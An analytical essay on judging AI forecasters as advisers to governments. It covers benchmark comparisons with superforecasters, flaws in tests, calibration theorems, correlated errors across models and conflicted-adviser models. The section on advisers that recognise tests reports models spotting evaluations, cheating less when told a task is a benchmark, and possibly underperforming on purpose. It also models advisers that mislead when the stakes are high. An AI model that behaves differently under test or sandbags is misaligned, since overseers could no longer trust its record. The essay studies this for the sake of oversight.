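Two organisations run the main comparisons between AI and human forecasters. One of them, the Forecasting Research Institute, runs ForecastBench, which takes some questions from prediction platforms ("market questions") and generates others automatically from databases of, for example, share prices and armed conflicts ("dataset questions"). In its 2024 comparison on 200 questions, expert human forecasters clearly beat the best model. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters still led with a score of 0.081, against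 0.101 for the best model (lower is better), but the median member of the public had dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. These test judgement better than dataset questions, which mostly involve looking up a lot of data and working out how often something happens.

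"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data could not rule out equality, and scarce data can rule out very little. The superforecasters' average is based on 521 resolved dataset questions and only 57 resolved market questions, although ForecastBench gives the two kinds equal weight. Superforecasters were still nominally first in a leaderboard snapshot described by Lightning Rod Labs, which was promoting its own forecasting model. They scored 69.3 and the company's model scored 67.7, on a scale where guessing earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100.

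The superforecasters also made all their predictions in 2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, they and the latest models answered none of the same questions, so the institute adjusts scores for each question's estimated difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this comparison gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

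Metaculus makes a more direct comparison in its FutureEval tournaments, where bots answer the same questions in the same week as human "Pros" selected for their records on the platform. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. In the spring tournament, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. To choose a team of ten bots to compare with the Pros, Metaculus used only the other 198 questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection.

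If an event happens, the bot team's score on that question is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability). A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The table gives the average score for each season in which Pros took part, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Did the Pros win by a statistically significant margin? |
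|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the Pros gave an 80 per cent chance to an event that then happened, a score of −20 would mean that the bots gave it about 65 per cent, and −1.25 would mean 79 per cent. The bots have clearly improved, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the spring result runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have a modest lead. In the summer, four of the ten Pros still individually outscored every bot.

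The most publicised result came on 5 September, when an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval, because anyone can enter and the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Its scoring also helps bots that can update every forecast every day, because it gives the most points to forecasters who stay close to the truth for longest. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, likens such wins to exhibition results.

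The best AI forecasters seem to be about as good as the best people on public questions that resolve within months, but none of these results shows clearly superhuman forecasting. The results also come from specialised systems, which typically combine several models with their own search tools. A leader who opens an ordinary chatbot is not using such a system. In the spring tournament, the best of the bots that Metaculus ran with a single standard prompt came 18th.

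Leaders mostly need conditional forecasts, and the evidence on those is less encouraging. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written in November after conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters. The institute is now testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game. Unlike a government with a real policy, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times to see what the decision caused.

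Forecasts about AI itself have also been poor. This summer, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in 2026. These are famous open problems in mathematics, including Navier-Stokes. One miss is compatible with good calibration, since events given a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in 20. But forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. They may have made one large error that affects many related questions, or their usual method of starting from historical frequencies may fail in this field.

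### Flaws in the tests

The quickest way to test an adviser is on past events, because the outcomes are already known. But those outcomes may also appear in the adviser's training data or in later articles that its search tool returns. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, looked for signs of this in its own evaluation by checking a sample of a model's searches for terms that became relevant only later, and found none. It still could not rule out that Claude Opus 5 had an advantage from training data that ran closer to the events, which would help the model search well even if the data contained none of the outcomes.

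ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid this problem by using only questions about future events. Metaculus also hides the Pros' forecasts so that bots cannot copy them. Copying is harder to prevent when a public market has a price for the same event. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from a forecasting company, argues that Brier scores reward systems for repeating that price, and that leading models add almost no information to it. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but the concern is reasonable. A secret operation has no market price for the adviser to repeat, so staff should include questions that no market covers.

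When most of the questions in a test are easy, good and mediocre advisers get similar overall scores. Suppose 90 out of 100 questions are so easy that any adviser gets 99 per cent of them right, and on the other ten a good adviser gets 70 per cent right and a mediocre one 50 per cent. Their overall scores will be about 96 and 94 per cent, although one is much better on the questions where a leader needs help. Staff should therefore report scores on hard questions separately, and decide which questions are hard before they see the adviser's answers.

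Bad questions are another problem. Even Metaculus, which writes questions professionally, had to annul 30 of the 327 in its spring tournament. Some bot makers also exploited questions whose answers had to be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. They put all of a forecast's probability on whole numbers and none in between, which raised the score without making the forecast more accurate. Human entrants could not easily do the same because they entered their forecasts by clicking on a screen. Metaculus now converts such questions to another format when it finds them. A government that scores its own adviser should have someone with no stake in the result judge the outcome of each question, even when the question has a clear threshold and a named source.

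A developer who tests many versions of an adviser may find one that passes by luck. If each of 20 versions of a useless adviser has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters raised the same objection to ForecastBench, where new systems enter every two weeks. The remedy is to test the winning version again on new questions.

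Short horizons are the hardest flaw to fix. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons. A leader planning a power grid or an alliance needs forecasts for 10 or 20 years ahead, and no AI system has existed long enough to have a track record over that period. Forethought suggests that training capable models only on old data would let researchers test long-range forecasts straight away. For example, they could score a model trained on text up to 2005 on its forecasts for 2025. They would have to keep every later document out of its training data. The resulting record would also belong to that model, while the leader would be taking advice from a different one trained on more recent data.

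## What a good track record cannot show

The forecaster who said "30 per cent" every morning gave useless forecasts, but she still had to know how often it rains in her city to be perfectly calibrated. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, as long as she chooses some of her forecasts at random.

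### Calibration without knowledge

She needs randomness because, if she followed a fixed rule, an opponent who knew it and controlled the weather could make every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points. He would make it rain whenever she was about to forecast a chance of rain below 50 per cent, and keep it dry otherwise.

Suppose it rained on 46 of the 100 days when a forecaster said 40 per cent, six more than she implied, and on 44 of the 100 days when she said 50 per cent, six fewer. Today she tosses a coin to choose between 40 and 50. This stops an opponent who controls the weather from spoiling her record, because he has to fix the weather before he sees how the coin lands.

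| Weather | If she says 40 | If she says 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Error on her 40s grows from 6 to 6.6 | Error on her 50s shrinks from 6 to 5.5 |
| Dry | Error on her 40s shrinks from 6 to 5.6 | Error on her 50s grows from 6 to 6.5 |

Whether or not it rains, the coin toss adds 0.05 to her total error on average, while her record grows by a day. If she forecast in steps of 1 point instead of 10, the toss would add only 0.005. If some forecast has no error yet, she uses that one. Otherwise, she can always find two neighbouring forecasts, one too low so far and the other too high, and toss a coin between them. She needs only her own past errors to choose the forecasts and to weight the coin when the two errors differ in size.

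*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the result from calibration to a very wide class of tests. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a review of the field, sets out two conditions for such a test. It must give a verdict after a finite number of forecasts, and anyone who knows the true probabilities must have a high chance of passing, such as 95 per cent, whatever those probabilities are. For every test that meets these conditions, a forecaster who knows nothing about the true probabilities can randomise their forecasts in a way that gives them the same chance of passing, whatever happens.

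The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the events. If the opponent had to announce the probabilities he was using, the forecaster could pass by repeating them, because the test must pass anyone who reports the true probabilities. The minimax theorem shows that, in games of this kind, it doesn't matter which player has to reveal a randomised strategy first. The forecaster therefore has a strategy that works even if the opponent announces nothing.

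Suppose a test lasts one day, and a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain but the day is dry. The tester can hardly fail her, because even a perfectly informed forecaster who says 70 per cent will see a dry day three times in ten. Keeping the test secret does not help, because she can treat it as a random choice among tests she knows, and a random choice among tests that meet the two conditions also meets them. Shmaya later proved that practically any test of one expert's next-day predictions has the same weakness, even if the tester can wait for ever.

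### What the theorems do not imply

The theorems prove that a strategy for passing exists, not that any adviser with a good record uses it. A good Brier score requires resolution as well as calibration, so the theorems also don't show that one is easy to get.

A tester cannot judge a lone forecaster's skill from her Brier score without knowing how predictable the events were. A score of 0.25 is terrible if it rains exactly every other day, but it is the best anyone could expect if rain is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss.

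The theorems also assume that the tester rules out nothing about how the world works, whereas a health ministry knows enough about influenza to rule out many possibilities. Stewart showed that testing is generally possible if the tester starts with some beliefs about the process and accepts a small chance of failing a true expert. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) presents a test for processes that a forecaster can learn from data. The expert names a date by which she will have learned enough to make a precise prediction about future frequencies, and the tester then checks that prediction.

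An ignorant forecaster may also need enormous computing power to pass a test. Vohra and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow devised a quick test that she could pass only if she could also find the prime factors of large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer. Foster and Vohra concluded that people should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. A ministry testing a superhuman adviser would be in much the same situation.

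A more realistic worry is an adviser that knows a lot and blurs what it knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an informed expert can pass a calibration test with forecasts that are less informative than the truth. Suppose the government restricts poultry farms in any month when the adviser puts the risk of a new farm outbreak at 20 per cent or more. Over 40 months the true risk is 40 per cent in ten of them and 10 per cent in the other thirty, so an honest adviser would trigger ten months of restrictions. A captured adviser that wants more of them says 20 per cent in all ten dangerous months and in twenty of the safer ones. The average risk in those thirty months is

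(10 × 40 + 20 × 10) / 30 = 20 per cent

so the adviser is perfectly calibrated, and the government restricts farms for three times as long as it should. The adviser's expected Brier score is 0.1425, when honest forecasts would have scored 0.1275. But the ministry sees only the 0.1425, and has nothing to compare it with.

### Comparing two forecasters

Leaders can test a forecaster by comparing it with a second one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. The tester needs no prior knowledge of the subject.

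The idea is to compare the probabilities that experts A and B gave to what actually happened:

ratio = (A's probability for outcome 1 × A's probability for outcome 2 × …) / (B's probability for outcome 1 × B's probability for outcome 2 × …)

The Metaculus scores for bots against Pros average the logarithm of the same ratio. Suppose A always forecasts 40 per cent, B always forecasts 30 per cent, and the true probability is 40 per cent. The ratio grows by a factor of 4/3 each time the event happens and falls to 6/7 of its previous value each time it doesn't. The ratio needs roughly 130 such disagreements to reach 20 to 1 in A's favour. If A always knows the true probabilities, the chance that B ever gets 20 to 1 ahead is at most 5 per cent, however B randomises its forecasts.

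*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a version based on calibration. For example, the tester looks at only the periods when one expert said 40 per cent and the other said 30. The event cannot have happened both 40 and 30 per cent of the time in those periods, so if there are enough of them, at least one expert must fail. An expert who knows the true probabilities will pass whatever her rivals do. An ignorant rival will fail for all but a small set of possible processes, though a set that is "small" in this technical sense is not necessarily improbable.

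These results come with conditions that matter to a government choosing between advisers:

- At least one adviser has to be well informed. Foster and Vohra describe a proof that if none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can still pass a test designed to pick out one who does. The winner of a comparison may simply be the less ignorant of two ignorant advisers.
- The advisers have to disagree, repeatedly, on questions that events will settle. If they always agree, the comparison cannot separate them, and they may share the same mistake.
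- Neither adviser should be able to work out the other's forecasts in advance. Someone who knows both the scoring method and her rival's algorithm faces a known test, and the theorems about lone forecasters apply again. Sealing the answers is not enough if one adviser can run a copy of the other.

A ministry could give rival suppliers the same few hundred questions and the same deadline, choosing mostly questions on which it expects them to disagree. The supplier that did best would earn some trust on similar questions.

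### Rare and unprecedented events

Suppose the winner has an excellent record on 300 influenza questions, such as next month's hospital admissions, the number of newly infected farms and the results of laboratory tests. The minister wants to know how much this record supports the winner's forecast of a 20 per cent chance of sustained human spread.

A good track record supports the part of the forecast that depends on reading surveillance data. It gives little evidence about whether the adviser can predict when scattered infections will turn into sustained spread, because there have been only four or five influenza pandemics since 1918. Staff can score predictions about some of the earlier steps, for example by asking the adviser how strongly a mutated virus will bind to human cells before a laboratory measures it. But an adviser could predict every such measurement correctly and still be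 wrong about whether the virus will spread.

An ordinary score also barely changes when an adviser misjudges the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose the adviser gives each of 50 other strains a 1 per cent chance of spreading among people when the true chance is 5 per cent. The mistake adds only (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 to its expected Brier score, too little for anyone to notice. If the strains are independent, the chance that none spreads and the record looks perfect is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. A government that relied on these forecasts would underestimate its expected losses by a factor of five.

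Foster and Vohra describe the same problem in finance, where fund managers can look good for years by taking risks that rarely go wrong but are ruinous when they do. Suppose a policy saves a government $1 billion in 19 years out of 20 and costs it $40 billion in the other. On average it loses about $1 billion a year, but an adviser who recommends it has a 60 per cent chance of getting through the first ten years without a loss.

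### Long horizons

An adviser can make good short-range forecasts by assuming that next month will look much like this one. This works less well over longer periods, where small errors compound. Suppose one adviser expects total cases to grow from the 31 infected farm workers by 10 per cent a week, and another expects 15 per cent. For two weeks ahead, they predict about 38 and 41 cases, a difference that random variation could easily hide. For a year ahead, they predict about 4,400 and 44,000.

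The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that human pundits did very badly at ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. According to a passage that Foster and Vohra quote, optimists gave a 65 per cent chance to rosy scenarios, which came true 15 per cent of the time, and pessimists gave a 70 per cent chance to bleak ones, which came true 12 per cent of the time. AI systems may do better at such long-range forecasts, but their success on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence that they will.

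Staff can score the adviser's forecasts separately at one, three, six and twelve months ahead to see how long its advantage over a simple baseline lasts. If it has no advantage at six months, the minister has little reason to trust its twelve-month forecast more than the historical frequency. A large advantage at twelve months counts in the adviser's favour, but doesn't show how well it would do at ten years.

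### Acting on the forecast

The cross-calibration test assumes that forecasts do not affect outcomes, which stops being true once a government acts on the advice. The adviser built its record under earlier policies, and the patterns it relied on may not hold under the new one.

For example, an adviser might predict hospital admissions very accurately from pharmacy sales of cough medicine. If the minister hands out cough medicine free, sales collapse and the adviser predicts few admissions, even though just as many people fall ill. She could not have foreseen this error from the adviser's record, because sales had tracked illness until then.

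In the vaccine decision, the adviser's record of ordinary forecasts mainly shows how well it predicts what will happen if policy stays as it is. The minister also needs to know what will happen if she buys the doses. To judge the adviser's answer to that, she needs a record of how well it predicted the effects of earlier interventions, ideally effects that randomised trials later measured. Three hundred good forecasts of hospital admissions cannot replace even a dozen of these predictions.

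### Advisers that recognise a test

An adviser may also perform well because it can tell that it is being tested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that some models can distinguish evaluations from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

There is strong evidence that AI models can tell evaluations from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Its main measure is roughly the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’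 safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

It is less clear how often models behave differently when they recognise a test, and Li and colleagues did not measure this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the effects varied in size and direction between models. It also cites one in which open-weight models' stated belief that they were in a test had at most small effects on their answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which also studied open models, found that recognising a test was only weakly related to behaving differently in it.

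Some results from newer models are more worrying. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a behavioural benchmark. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The comparison used only one task, and peralice calls the whole post, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

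In its audit of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal workings. An AI judge concluded that in 43 per cent of transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

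Most of this research concerns safety and conduct, not forecasting, so it applies only indirectly to an adviser's Brier score. A good score does show some competence, because an adviser can't reliably give right answers that it has no way of knowing. The score may also understate what the adviser can do. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that models could deliberately underperform in evaluations.

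What the score cannot establish is that the adviser will use its competence for the leader when a great deal depends on the answer. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her adviser would mislead her on a decision as large as the vaccine purchase. If such an adviser would answer routine questions just as well as a loyal one, then a good record is equally likely in either case:

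P(good record | loyal) / P(good record | misleads when stakes are high) = 1

Her 5 per cent should stay at 5 per cent after ten good forecasts or ten thousand.

Seed questions are especially easy to recognise as tests because they have clear thresholds, dates and sources, and often nothing seems to depend on the answer. Staff can partly correct for this by also scoring forecasts from real consultations, including ones that led to expensive decisions, and by checking whether the adviser does worse as the stakes rise. But leaders make few decisions as large as going to war, and nobody can disguise one as a routine question. For decisions that large, a leader needs evidence about the adviser's aims that does not come from its record.

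## Getting a second opinion

A minister who cannot learn an adviser's aims from its record can put the same question to another adviser. If they give opposite answers, at least one is wrong, and she can tell this without following either's reasoning. If they agree, she should be more confident, but how much more depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

### What agreement is worth

Take a yes-or-no question and two advisers that are each right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. They agree on those 82 per cent, so

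P(right | they agree) = 0.81 / 0.82 = 98.8 per cent

Now suppose that the second adviser repeats 60 per cent of the first one's errors, although each is still right 90 per cent of the time. Both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 per cent of questions, and each is wrong alone on 4 per cent. That leaves 86 per cent on which both are right:

P(right | they agree) = 0.86 / 0.92 = 93.5 per cent

In Goldman's terms, agreement from the independent adviser multiplies the minister's odds by 9, while agreement from the adviser with correlated errors multiplies them by only 1.6. The table compares both with a less accurate adviser whose errors are independent.

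| Second adviser | Chance the answer is right when both agree | Share of the first adviser's errors it contradicts | Share of all questions on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent accurate, independent errors | 98.8% | 90% | 18% |
| 90 per cent accurate, repeats 60 per cent of errors | 93.5% | 40% | 8% |
| 70 per cent accurate, independent errors | 95.5% | 70% | 34% |

A second adviser that is wrong three times in ten, but whose errors are independent of the first adviser's, can be a better check than one that is wrong once in ten but tends to make the same mistakes as the first. However, the less accurate adviser also raises false alarms. If the first adviser is right on 90 of every 100 questions, the second will wrongly contradict it on about 27 of those 90.

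### How often language models make the same mistakes

The 60 per cent figure is realistic for leading models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two answers in 400 cases where the preferred answer was known. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. At that accuracy and correlation, one model repeats about 60 per cent of another's errors. Using models from different companies made little difference. Across six leading models, errors correlated about as strongly between companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

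Adding more advisers of this kind soon stops helping. If n advisers have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For the three models above that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4, and even a hundred such models would be worth fewer than two.

An earlier and much larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

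Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because two accurate models will both be marked wrong when the key is wrong. This could matter a great deal for the most accurate models. If 5 per cent of the key in the first experiment were wrong, three models with fully independent errors would show a correlation of about 0.56. Hossain and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the labels and found that the correlation hardly changed, but they used ten weaker models, whose own errors far outnumber any in the key.

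*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) describes a medical test that depends less on an answer key. Seven AI systems were given 32 real patient cases, and doctors graded their answers against what had happened to the patients. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases, and on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases a majority chose the same wrong option. But doctors had picked the cases because they expected the systems to fail them, and several of the wrong options were the systems' own answers to open questions. Pairs of systems both passed or both failed a case 74 per cent of the time, only modestly more than the 67 per cent expected if they failed independently.

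A majority vote among models can do worse than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often produced a different one. This is partly because the models made similar mistakes. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Weak models in the group would also lower the vote's score.

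Agreement between models is better evidence that an answer is correct when there are many possible wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve the same problems separately. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the four never all agreed on a wrong answer, because their wrong answers differed. On a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, they agreed on a wrong answer 14 per cent of the time.

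A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two advisers that are both wrong will always agree. Suppose the minister instead asks an open question, and advisers that are both wrong give the same wrong answer only a quarter of the time. With the correlated advisers in the table, an answer they agree on would be right 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.015) = 98.3 per cent of the time. She should therefore ask what the government ought to do about the influenza strain before she asks whether it should spend $3 billion on vaccine.

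Asking one adviser the same question many times is no substitute for asking a second adviser. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which students on a graduate course asked a model each question 50 times. When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to a hard science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. Newer models make fewer errors than GPT-4.1, but asking again still cannot reveal an error that a model makes every time.

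Evidence on forecasting is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so even two forecasters who both knew the true probabilities would have a correlation of 1. The models' shared bias is more telling. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and a minister who averaged their forecasts would have kept most of that bias.

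### Why the errors overlap

Spiro suggests three causes but did not test them. Developers train on much of the same public text, use similar architectures, and adjust their models with feedback from human raters, who may reward the same habits. If an influential paper on influenza is wrong, every supplier's model has probably learned from it, so changing suppliers will not correct the mistake.

There is some evidence that shared methods lead models to make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same basic architecture. But accurate models had more errors in common even when they differed in both, so company and architecture can't be the whole explanation.

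The role of human raters is less clear. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models extra training on human preferences, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The training was brief and used only about 200 examples, so the result is weak evidence of how months of feedback affect a leading model.

Training can also make a model's errors more distinctive. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested commonsense reasoning and found that the weaker open models failed on largely the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the least similar to other models'. A government can look for suppliers whose models make different errors, but it needs to measure how much those errors overlap on the kinds of questions it will ask.

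### Advisers with interests of their own

A second opinion is less likely to catch an honest mistake when both advisers tend to make the same errors. Economists have studied a different problem, in which advisers know the truth but don't want what the leader wants. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed how such a conflict of interest limits how precisely a single adviser can credibly inform a decision-maker.

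Suppose a country may need anywhere from 0 to 100 million vaccine doses, with every number equally likely, and buying too many is as bad as buying too few. The AI adviser has the exact number but is biased toward buying 10 million more than the country needs. If the minister trusted its figures, it would add 10 million to the true number. If she subtracted 10 million to correct for this, it would add 20 million. Any fixed correction would lead it to exaggerate more, so she can't rely on any exact figure it gives.

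The adviser can still credibly tell her whether the need is below or above 30 million. She then buys the middle of that range, which is 15 million doses if she hears "below" and 65 million if she hears "above". If the need were exactly 30 million, the adviser would want her to buy 40 million, which is equally far from 15 and 65 million. For any lower need it prefers that she buy 15 million, and for any higher need 65 million, so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted her to buy at least 25 million extra doses, she would learn nothing even from this message.

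The model assumes that the adviser can say anything without penalty, that the minister cannot check what it says, and that she knows how biased it is. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that this kind of model suits language models, which give advice after seeing the facts and cannot commit to honesty in a way outsiders could verify. But a minister will rarely know the size of an AI adviser's bias, or even its direction. An AI adviser may also be less calculating than the theory assumes. People in lab versions of the game often reveal more than the theory predicts, and the same paper hypothesises that models trained to follow instructions will too.

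Competition helps most when advisers can hide facts but cannot get away with lying about them. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this case in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). The leader in the earlier example heard only the four facts that favoured an operation and put its chance of success at 94 per cent. A rival adviser that wanted to stop the operation would report the six unfavourable facts, and the leader would arrive at the correct 20 per cent without knowing what either adviser wanted.

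A second opinion works only if, whenever the leader is about to make the wrong decision, some adviser prefers the right one and has the facts to prove it. Two AI advisers might meet this condition on matters that staff can look up, but not on superhuman reasoning, because nobody on the staff can check the proof. Separate suppliers may also share the same interests. If a leader asks whether to regulate AI companies, every supplier may prefer the same wrong answer.

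An adviser with no stake in the decision can also be biased. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models chatbots that seek only the user's approval. If the minister let two such advisers know which answer she hoped for, both would favour it, and she could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

*A Model of Expertise* (Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, 2001) analyzes advice from two fully informed experts who speak in turn and whose claims nobody can check. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting them both is never better than consulting only the less biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and letting them reply to each other can reveal the whole truth. To use this result, the minister would have to know which way each AI adviser is biased. The model also assumes that experts never make honest mistakes. AI advisers might,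 so a second one with the same bias could still help catch errors.

Asking advisers to answer at the same time can help even when they share a bias. Suppose both want 10 million more doses than are needed, and the minister acts on the lower of their two figures. If one adviser tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the minister ignores the higher figure. But two copies of one model could each predict that the other would exaggerate, and so both inflate their figures without communicating.

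Marco Battaglini found a more hopeful result in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002). When a decision has several dimensions, two informed experts can reveal everything, even if both have large biases, as long as the biases point in different directions. The decision-maker relies on each expert only where that expert's interests match hers. For example, one adviser may want the minister to buy too many doses but not care which regions get them, while another favours one region but does not care about the total. The minister can then trust the first on the regions and the second on the total.

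To use this method, she would need to know both advisers' biases, but an adviser with a hidden loyalty conceals its bias. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a related result, that competition can force misaligned AI suppliers to inform the user fully if their biases roughly cancel out when suitably weighted. Nobody has shown that the biases of today's suppliers cancel out in this way. If developers train their models on the same data and use similar raters, some of the models' biases probably point in the same direction.

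### Team B

Leaders whose adviser has no natural opponent sometimes appoint one. In 1976 the director of the CIA, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts examine the classified evidence behind the agency's estimates of Soviet forces. The panel on Soviet strategic objectives, chaired by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Its members already thought the United States was underestimating the Soviet threat.

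Team B concluded that the CIA had underestimated the Soviet threat. The panel strongly influenced that year's official estimate, and someone leaked its findings to the press. It predicted that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. Raymond Garthoff of the Brookings Institution later compared the panel's criticisms with declassified records. He found that nearly all of them were wrong, and that Team B's corrections on specific points always made the danger look greater.

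Pipes maintained that Team B had been right on the main question, because Soviet doctrine aimed at winning a nuclear war. The political scientist Richard Betts replied that hardly anyone disputed that Soviet military doctrine was offensive. He thought Team B had confused how the Soviets would fight a war with whether they wanted one, and he saw much evidence that they wanted to avoid it.

The panel had access to the same secrets as the CIA, so lack of evidence does not explain its errors. Its dissent was nearly worthless because of how officials chose its members. If a panel would report a greater threat whether or not one existed, its disagreement is worth as little as the agreement of Goldman's disciple. Bush himself concluded that the exercise had started a process that "lends itself to manipulation for purposes other than estimative accuracy".

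Anyone can create a Team B from an AI system by telling it to argue that a risk is higher than the official estimate. In a debate between AI systems, the judge knows that each side was assigned its position. A leader is more likely to be misled when an aide presents such an argument as an independent finding.

### A protocol for second opinions

1. Choose suppliers whose models make different errors. The ministry can give candidates 500 questions with known answers, including those it uses to compare their forecasts. If each model gets about 50 wrong, independent models would share about five errors, and models like those in the table's second row would share about 30. Brand names are a poor guide. Kim and colleagues found that models sold by Google and by a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had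 announced a connection. If the ministry has too few settled questions, it can compare the models' writing. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a file-compression program to measure how many patterns 38 models' answers had in common. Pairs with the fewest common patterns had about half as much excess overlap in their errors on other tests as pairs with the most. Whether choosing such pairs leads to better decisions remains untested.

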